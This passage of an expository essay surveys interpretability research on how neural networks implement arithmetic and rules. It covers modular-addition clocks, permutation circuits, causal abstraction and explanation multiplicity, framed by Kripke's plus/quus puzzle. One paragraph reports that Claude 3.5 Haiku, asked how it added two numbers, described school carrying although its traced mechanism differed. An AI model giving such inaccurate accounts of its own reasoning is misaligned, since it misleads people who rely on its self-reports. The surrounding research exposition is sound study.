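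Their case for that conclusion is weaker than their case against trusting correct answers. They expect a system that follows a rule to keep following it as the inputs grow, or to decline gradually for practical reasons such as limited memory. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B's final answers does decline gradually. In another of their tests, the models failed although they had mastered the individual steps. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6 per cent of single calculations right, such as adding or squaring small numbers. When it had to combine up to five of them and give only the result, it got 27.5 per cent right. When the prompt listed the steps and asked for each intermediate result, it got 97.2 per cent right. On Warren's account, to mean plus, a person needs the single steps and the right way of linking them. Llama-3.1-8B had the steps, but whether it linked them correctly depended on the prompt.

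The paper also tested a limited range of models. The ten open models in the main experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the strongest of 2026. Only five of them took the test with the written rule. The researchers switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode and gave the models no calculator or other tools. Stronger models, for which the paper reports no results, might well add 35-digit numbers without a mistake. Like any finite test, that would not rule out rivals of plus that differ from it only on longer numbers. And if a stronger model gave only the sums, its correct answers would not show which computation had produced them, just as Qwen's 90 did not.

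## Small networks whose rule was read from the weights

Researchers can sometimes find out which computation produces a network's answers by examining its weights. If they find that a network adds column by column, with the same steps for each column, they can predict its answers for numbers that nobody has tried. They can also rule out quus, unless something else in the weights makes the network answer 5 for large numbers. This argument needs a nearly complete account of the mechanism, because any part left out could contain an exception. Researchers have come closest to such an account with very small networks that do arithmetic.

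### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours do on a clock, so 68 + 57 is 12 instead of 125. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. There are $113^{8{,}939}$ rules that fit all the training pairs, a number with 18,353 digits.

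During the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised the answers, getting every training pair right but doing badly on the test pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built a general method, while its test results stayed poor. It then lost the memorised answers, and after about 10,000 passes in total its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*.

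A memorised table and the general method agree on every training pair, so the data alone could not determine which one a network learned. *Weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights, favoured the general method, which needs smaller weights than the table. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched from the table to the general method.

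The general method treats each number as a position on a circle. Choose a whole number $k$, called a frequency, and let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The two inputs $a$ and $b$ then lie at the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the school formulas for adding angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

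$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$, which lies at the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos\gamma\,\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \sin\gamma\,\sin(\alpha+\beta),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency isn't enough in practice, because the answers next to the right one on the circle score 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that lies close to the right one on one circle lies far from it on another.

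### Kripke's sum, modulo 113

Take 68 + 57 again. At frequency 14, the number 68 lies 152.9 degrees round the circle and 57 lies 22.3 degrees round. The two angles add up to 175.2 degrees, which is where 12 lies. The number 5 lies at 223.0 degrees, or 47.8 degrees away, and the cosine of 47.8 degrees is 0.67. With equal weight on the five frequencies, which is roughly but not exactly what the network uses, the scores are:

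| Frequency | Score for 12 | Score for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.97 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.80 |
| 52 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Total | 5 | −0.43 |

The best wrong answers, 28 and 109, score 2.59 each.

Suppose that 68 + 57 was not among the training pairs. Then a quus-like rule that gives 5 for this pair and the ordinary sum modulo 113 for all others fits the training data perfectly. But the network's scores depend only on $a+b$, so 68 + 57 gets the same scores as 60 + 65, 0 + 12 and every other pair that adds up to 12 modulo 113. About 34 of these 113 pairs were in the training set, with 12 as the right answer. The network cannot output 5 for one of these pairs and 12 for the rest unless its weights contain a further computation that picks out 68 and 57.

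### How the researchers checked the method

Nanda and colleagues first looked for regular waves in the network's weights using a *Fourier transform*, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The table of inputs used only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies to any real extent, and later parts of the network used 5 of those 6. They then followed the computation through the layers and found that the weights that produce the final scores closely matched ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The activations along those directions were close to multiples of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, as the formulas require. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

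The third kind of evidence came from altering the network. The researchers measured the effect by the *loss*, which is close to zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the parts that the method needs lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the other parts of the output weren't helping with the sums.

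A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for only 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores, so the other 5 per cent could contain an exception. The network's average loss on the test pairs, $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, rules this out. If the network had given the right answer a probability below one half for even one test pair, the average would have been more than 300 times larger.

An observer who only wants to rule out quus could therefore skip the mechanism and run all 12,769 pairs, which takes a computer a moment. The mechanism explains why no exception turns up, and it would support the same conclusion for a task with too many cases to run. It doesn't extend the network beyond the numbers 0 to 112, because the network has a separate learned entry for each of those and none for 113 or 500. Someone could add entries that follow the cosine formula, and the mechanism would then handle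 them correctly, but the training doesn't determine what those entries should be.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They call the method of adding angles the *clock*. They found a second method, the *pizza*, in networks with weakened attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input.

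A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if it were finding the right slice. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock has to multiply the numbers that represent the two inputs, while the pizza just adds them. The pizza's score for an answer $c$ is approximately

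$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first comes from the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a circle gives little information about the sum when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 all lie at the centre, although the three sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network that Zhong's team studied in most detail had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If two inputs differ by 26, the first factor is 0.03 on the first circle, so that circle gives almost no useful information about their sum. On the other two circles it is 0.53 and 0.34, which is enough for them to compensate.

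When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, the pizza network got 91.4 per cent right and the clock network got 100 per cent.

Complete networks of both kinds get every pair right, so they have the same extension and no test of their answers can tell them apart. They differ in how strongly they favour the right answer, which depends on the difference between the inputs in a pizza network but hardly does in a clock network. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores of the network that Zhong's team had identified as a pizza, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have seemed a good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) warns against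 this mistake. The clock's set of waves explained 81 per cent of the variation in artificial scores made with the pizza formula, and the pizza's set explained 81 per cent of the variation in artificial clock scores. A good fit therefore supports an account of a mechanism only when researchers have compared it with the fit of rival accounts.

The method a network learned depended on its design. When Zhong's team gradually restored normal attention, the networks switched rather sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once, and many used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had inputs arranged in circles by the team's strict criterion, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve,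 most of which the team left unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which seems too strong given these figures.

### Finding the right order for the numbers

Modular multiplication shows how much the rule an observer finds depends on their tools. Small networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier researchers who looked for waves in these networks found all the frequencies present and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used a tool suited to addition.

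Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number except 0. Multiplying two of these numbers therefore means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is the second power of 3 and 4 is the fourth, so their product is the sixth power, which is 1. This is correct because 8 is 1 modulo 7. The network multiplies in the same way for a larger prime. If an observer lists the numbers in order of their exponents, the waves become as few and regular as in addition, and the method is again the clock.

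The weights are the same in either order. An observer who assumed the usual order would have concluded that the network had no simple rule, much as someone who knew only "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" complicated. Unlike the grue speaker, this observer could find the better order by trying several, because the weights already contained all the evidence.

### A dispute over shuffles

In 2023 two teams analyzed the same kind of network, trained on the same task, and reported different algorithms. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name that single one, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases. The 120 rearrangements, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call a *group*. Addition modulo 113 is another group, in which each number stands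 for a rotation.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square grid of numbers. Mathematicians know how to choose these matrices so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To score a possible answer, the network would multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the *trace*, is largest when the answer is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the same as the clock.

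The evidence was similar to that for the clock. The team found patterns from two sets of matrices, one with a single number for each shuffle and one with a four-by-four grid. Together these accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Networks trained from different random starting weights often used different sets of matrices, so the team concluded that networks share a general algorithm but differ in the details.

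Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found something simpler. Many of the units check a single fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose that the first shuffle moves this card to place $m$, and that the second moves whatever is in place $n$ to place 1. The combined shuffle then moves the card to place 1 exactly when $m = n$. A unit can test this by adding two values, one for $n$ and one for $m$. The values for the five possible places $n$ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and those for $m$ are the same with opposite signs, so the total is zero only if $m$ and $n$ are equal. Because a unit replaces negative totals with zero, the network needs a second unit with all the signs reversed to detect those cases. There are 25 such facts to check, one for each pair of starting and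 final places, and together they identify the combined shuffle. Other units do the same with other ways of dividing up the shuffles.

Stander and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this account. For the four-by-four matrices, the trace equals the number of cards that a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. When a possible answer is scored, the trace equals the number of cards that the answer and the correct shuffle put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts matching cards therefore produces nearly the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and computes the trace. The team wrote that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data".

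The researchers then looked for predictions on which the theories differ. If pairs of units with opposite signs work together, each pair in effect computes the absolute value of the total. So they replaced the units' usual nonlinear step with an absolute value. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell far below its already tiny value. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. They also searched the middle layer for products of matrices and found none, apart from the trivial case of single numbers.

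Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each team had overlooked part of the structure. They found that the matrices do appear in the weights, but in a special form. For the four-by-four matrices, the network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, one for each card, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges the points in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. So the matrices that Chughtai's team found and the card positions that Stander's team found are two aspects of one arrangement.

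On their account, the network's score for a possible answer depends approximately only on how that answer differs from the right one, whichever two shuffles the network received. The same property made the clock treat 68 + 57 like 0 + 12. A network that follows this pattern closely has the same margin for every pair, so it can't make a quus-like exception for one of them.

### Proofs from the weights

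All three accounts of the shuffle network give the right answer in all 14,400 cases, so researchers can't choose between them by checking answers. Wu's team chose by asking which one helps prove that the network is accurate. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

The proof comes from a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a minimum for the network's accuracy that is guaranteed even if the explanation is false. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the right answer's margin over the others in that network. It then calculates from the weights how far the real scores could be from the ideal ones. In the example of 68 + 57, the ideal score was 5 for the right answer and at most 2.59 for any other. If the program can show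 that no real score is more than 1.2 away from its ideal value, the right answer always scores highest. The ideal margin is the same for every pair, so the program doesn't have to check them one by one.

A formula that explains 95 per cent of the variation may still have a few bizarre exceptions, whereas a proof like this rules them out if it guarantees 100 per cent accuracy. A guarantee of 95 per cent allows up to 720 wrong answers among the 14,400, but the program has at least accounted for every part of the weights.

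Wu and colleagues wrote a program that guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. Using only the two earlier explanations, they found no useful guarantee that was faster to compute than trying every pair. This is good evidence that their explanation captures more of the mechanism, though they may have missed a proof based on the earlier ones. For the other 55 per cent of the networks, the same explanation gave a guarantee below 95 per cent.

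The method saves little time for the work it takes, since anyone can run all 14,400 cases. It would be valuable for networks with too many inputs to try, but there it has a serious problem. The proof has to treat any part of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover as noise that always pushes in the worst possible direction. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that these worst-case errors build up from one step of the computation to the next. Its networks had a single layer and only had to find the largest of several numbers, yet every attempt to shorten one part of the calculation failed. Real language models have dozens of layers and far more unexplained structure.

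### Language models that add

Unlike these small networks, language models are not trained specifically for arithmetic, and their inputs have no convenient limit such as 112. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in 2025 that several medium-sized language models add with a version of the clock. The models place each number on several circles with different periods, and also along a line that represents its size. A circle with period 10, for instance, puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point, so it represents the last digit. The study used numbers below 100. The circles would work equally well for larger numbers, but they put 14 and 114 at the same points, so any extension like that of plus depends on how far the line continues and how accurately the model reads it.

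Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined individual units and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". For example, one unit may respond when an input falls within a certain range and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single unit adds, but together they usually give the right sum the highest score. Such a mechanism has no general step that it repeats for larger numbers. It matches plus only as far as training has produced suitable units, and beyond that its answers could be anything.

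Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths that combine to give 95. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. The last-digit path would work for numbers of any length, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the inputs. The estimating path would have to become more precise as the numbers grew. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in school.

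Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12 as the small networks do, although the circle formed by its activations for the months suggests that it does.

The researchers showed this by transplanting activations between questions. When they put part of the model's activity on "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Conversely, activity from the question about August made the model answer 14 to an unrelated sum. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63 per cent of the transplants from questions it had got wrong, it had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) and then converted it into the wrong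 month.

Most of the addition happens in 28 units in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the units of this type in that layer. The model uses nearly the same units for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off reduced its accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other units of this type reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 units form groups, and each group tracks the sum on a circle with period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

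All of these periods divide 100, so sums of 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The circles alone therefore give addition modulo 100, which agrees with plus for sums below 100 and differs from it from 100 on. The transplants partly reflected this. When the researchers moved activity for 14 from a question about months into a plain sum, the model often raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 became the more probable of the two. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it answers questions about dates and times, because the sums involved are always small. For plain sums up to 200 it usually does get the hundreds right, so something else must supply them. The researchers think they missed some units with longer periods, because without the other units the model lost accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers.

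Adding longer numbers also requires carrying, and models write the first digit of an answer before the rest, even though that digit can depend on the last column. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined models that add several numbers at once and found that their activations cluster in ten regions, one for each digit the model might write next. Errors were concentrated between these regions. This looks more like a model misjudging close cases of plus than one following a different rule. But a trained network's errors recur, so its weights could equally well implement a rule that differs from plus on exactly those sums.

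## Networks that support several explanations at once

Two people who can see all of a network's weights may still describe the network differently. Three teams studied networks that compose permutations, and each gave a different account of how they work, with the last account covering more of the weights. In other cases, several accounts might fit the same mechanism equally well. Philosophers have argued about one such case, a speaker's knowledge of grammar, since 1970.

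### Which grammar a speaker follows

In the 1960s the American linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that people have *tacit knowledge* of grammar, meaning that rules guide their speech even if they can't state them. Quine objected that different sets of rules can fit the same speech. One grammar might build "Ann feeds the dog" by joining "feeds" to "the dog" and then adding "Ann", while another joins "Ann" to "feeds" first. If both grammars produce exactly the same sentences, nothing the speaker says can show which one she follows.

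The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered that the rules can differ in what they imply about causes inside the speaker. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If it completes ten sentences about the Eiffel Tower correctly, it may have memorised them separately, or it may process all ten through one shared component. The answers are the same either way, but altering the shared component changes all ten, whereas altering one memorised link changes only one. Davies therefore required each pattern in the answers to have "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" inside the system.

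Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw nothing constant that could trigger the shared component. Budding replies that modern language models give similar inputs similar activations, and that this is enough to send them through the same processing. Her main evidence, which she calls preliminary, is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to other phrasings, and the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

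This kind of intervention can distinguish a shared component from a list of memorised answers, but it doesn't show that only one account of the component fits. To test that, researchers need a way to compare a whole algorithm with a network, step by step.

### Swapping activations between two runs

The usual way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is the *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm first works out whether each pair matches ($B_1$ for the first pair, $B_2$ for the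 second), then answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same.

In a simplified version of their example network, each object is a 0 or a 1, and the first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \max(x_1-x_2,0), \quad h_2 = \max(x_2-x_1,0), \quad h_3 = \max(x_3-x_4,0), \quad h_4 = \max(x_4-x_3,0).$$

The output is $|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)|$, and an output of zero means yes. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together stand for $B_1$, with two zeros meaning "match", and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ stand for $B_2$ in the same way.

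On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the four units are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the network answers no. On the input 0, 1, 1, 1, only the second pair matches, so the units are 0, 1, 0, 0 and the network again answers no. If we repeat the first run with $h_3$ and $h_4$ copied from the second, all four units are 0 and the network answers yes. The algorithm also gives yes when it combines "match" for the first pair of the first input with "match" for the second pair of the second input. The network answers no on both original inputs, so this agreement is some evidence that $h_3$ and $h_4$ play the role of $B_2$.

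The *interchange accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. At 100 per cent, researchers call the alignment perfect. Trained networks often represent the quantities along directions instead of in single units, so researchers apply a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to a layer's activations, swap one of the resulting coordinates, and apply the function in reverse. They usually train the map to make the accuracy as high as possible. In trained networks that solved the matching task, Geiger's group found no alignment with single units or sets of units, but a rotation of one layer was enough to reveal the algorithm.

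### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like this leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first deleted units and connections in every combination and kept each remaining circuit that still gave all the right answers. There were 85 of these perfect circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates together computed XOR and always agreed with the activations. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in all.

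A hand-made network shows how this happens. Let $u$ be the sum of the two inputs. Let $v$ be 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 if neither input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is $0.2 + 0.8u - 1.8v - 0.2w$, and anything above 0.5 counts as yes.

| Inputs that are 1 | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Output | Output without $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
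| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gives the right answers without $w$, so it contains at least two perfect circuits. In the full network, $u$ also has two readings. If the cut-off is 0.5, $u$ means "at least one", and the network computes "at least one but not both". If the cut-off is 1.5, $u$ means "both", and the network computes "neither both nor none". The test does reject some readings, such as the second reading of $u$ in the circuit without $w$, where $u$ and $v$ would both mean "both" and nothing would distinguish an input with one 1 from an input with none.

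Méloux and colleagues then started from algorithms instead. They listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, chose two, and searched the network for places that aligned perfectly with either one under interchange interventions. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each formula.

As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. They also undercount the circuit readings, because the team examined only circuits that omit a good part of the network. When the researchers trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the gates increased from one to four, but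 did not clearly change beyond that. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less unused capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training. But a preference for simplicity didn't reduce the list to one, and the researchers doubt that anyone should dismiss an explanation for using one more unit than another. They also ask whether a single explanation is necessary, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

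### When the map contains the algorithm

An alignment has two parts, the algorithm and the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if the map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as texts do.
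2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and write the result of each step into separate coordinates. After a swap, the map must turn the new coordinates back into activations. The third condition ensures that it can choose activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm gives. The map in effect contains the algorithm, so the alignment provides little evidence about the network.

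The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task, but the researchers tested some. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Ann and Tom found a coin. Tom gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". Their candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses accordingly. With a powerful map, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights.

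Two further results limit what this means in practice. A map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on others, so it had relied on the particular names. On the matching task, one algorithm only copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every map the researchers trained. Although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, training may not find it.

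### Why restricting the map brings simplicity back

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, whose coordinates are weighted sums of the activations. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability and came close to 100 per cent only once training was complete, whereas a powerful map scored nearly that from the start. The researchers took this as a hint in favour of linear maps but said they couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may have learned part of it.

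The restriction to linear maps has a justification that doesn't depend on anybody's vocabulary. Each layer starts with weighted sums, so it can use a quantity that lies along a direction in a single step. A grue speaker can't replace the colour axis $h$ with the product $hs$ using a linear map. But four more units were enough to turn grue into a direction in the next layer, so the restriction only limits which concepts an observer can find in a given layer. It can also miss real structure, because small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can store sequences of symbols in a pattern that no linear map separates.

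Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some permitted map aligns the two, however complicated the map, because the map tells a researcher how to control the network. But they deny that every such alignment explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't observed, and an algorithm helps only if the system handles new inputs the same way as old ones. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers looking for such algorithms tend to propose short, general ones. They think this is reasonable, partly because people and networks both seem to generalise in ways that favour short descriptions.

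A limit on maps therefore works like a preference for short description length. A rotation of a layer takes far fewer bits to describe than a map with a separate entry for every name, so it is preferred in any ordinary language. The preference is much weaker when two rivals both have short maps. Geiger and colleagues give an example from the matching task. Their second algorithm checks whether the first pair matches ($D_1$), computes the final answer directly from all four objects ($D_2$), and outputs $D_2$. It never checks the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, $D_1$ is "match" and $D_2$ is "no", so the second pair doesn't match. With this one-line translation, the second algorithm counts as an implementation of the first.

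Many people would deny that a child who used the second algorithm was thinking about whether the last two faces match. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this intuition is about prediction. If a child has learned the first algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. We don't have this reason to expect success from a child who learned the second algorithm, because it computes the answer from all four objects at once.

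### A linear map that uses an idle unit

Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed with a thought experiment. Suppose that one direction in a layer, $n$, is −1 after a singular subject and +1 after a plural one, and that later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". Now add a unit $g$ that is −3 after a masculine noun and +3 after a feminine one, with no connections to later layers. The model's output is the same for every sentence as it was before. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces $n$ and $g$ with two new coordinates:

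$$z = \frac{n+g}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r = \frac{n-g}{\sqrt 2}.$$

For "The man next to the counter", $n$ is −1 and $g$ is −3. For "The woman next to the counter", $n$ is −1 and $g$ is +3. If we copy $z$ from the woman's sentence into the man's and keep $r$, both $z$ and $r$ are $2/\sqrt2$. Rotating back gives $n = (z+r)/\sqrt2 = 2$, so the model writes "are". This happens because the rotation carries the difference in $g$, which the model never uses, into $n$, which it uses to choose the verb. The noun's gender therefore appears to control the verb's number.

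The same team reports finding what it calls *parasite features* in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps it used were linear and only slightly more general than rotations. High interchange accuracy with a linear map is therefore not enough to show that the network itself uses the connection.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that need two steps, for example from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question and each model, he chose a separate group of 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the halfway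 answer, such as "France", to the right one. He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units, and in 17 of the 28 cases he found two subsets with no units in common that were each enough to change the preference. The same units had a similar effect when he rephrased the question, but a much weaker one on other questions.

These results rule out the claim that one particular subset is indispensable. They don't show that two explanations conflict, because two different sets of four units can each be enough in a network with some redundancy. Yavuz's paper is a single-author preprint, and he identified the separate subsets from the model's scores without checking what text it would generate.

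*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou et al., 2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. If that is typical, two analysts could publish different circuits without disagreeing about how the model behaves. The European Union requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same statement, and reaches a less comfortable result.

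Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as how to switch off a component, how to score the result and where to set the cut-off. Mahale took the options for seven kinds of choice from published implementations and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many connections it involves. More than half of the combinations yielded no circuit that met the cut-off. Among the 7,561 that did, 73.2 per cent of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that the behaviour arises in the early layers and involves many connections. The next most common (28 per cent) was that it arises in the late layers and involves few.

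Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When the statement mentions only the layers and the circuits compared are the same size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differ, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. The tool therefore finds something, but little that is stable.

Mahale also tested whether his circuits were interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of examples, roughly what chance would produce given how often each was right. He concludes that they don't share one mechanism. But a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest got barely half of the examples right. Some of the disagreement is therefore between poor explanations, and better quality control might remove it. The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. He has planned a replication on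 a second model but hasn't reported it.

### Which disagreements a test can settle

Some of these rival explanations differ only in how they describe the network. In the XOR example, someone who calls $u$ "at least one" and someone who calls it "both" expect the same activation for each input, provided that they state their cut-offs. No run of the network can count against either of them. An auditor who wants to know what the network will do can use either name.

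Other explanations predict different activations or answers on untried inputs, so researchers can refute them by running the network. Yavuz found 12 units in a small model whose removal weakened its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent. If the units stored which city is the capital, their activations would differ between a question about Paris and one about Stockholm. They hardly differed, and replacing them with the activations from another question left the preference unchanged. The explanation in the gender example also fails this test, because a model that let gender control the verb would write "The woman next to the counter are" without any intervention.

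A claim about an intervention is harder to refute, because "swap the value of $B_2$" means a different change to the network under each map. Researchers who choose the map after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits, just as a person can invent a language in which her favourite hypothesis is short. They should therefore fix the map first and then test it on new inputs, as Sutter's team did with unfamiliar names. Quine's question about grammars has the same kind of answer. Two grammars that agree on every sentence and on the effect of every intervention differ only in description. If they imply different effects from the same physical change, an experiment can decide between them, at least for a system whose internal parts people can change.

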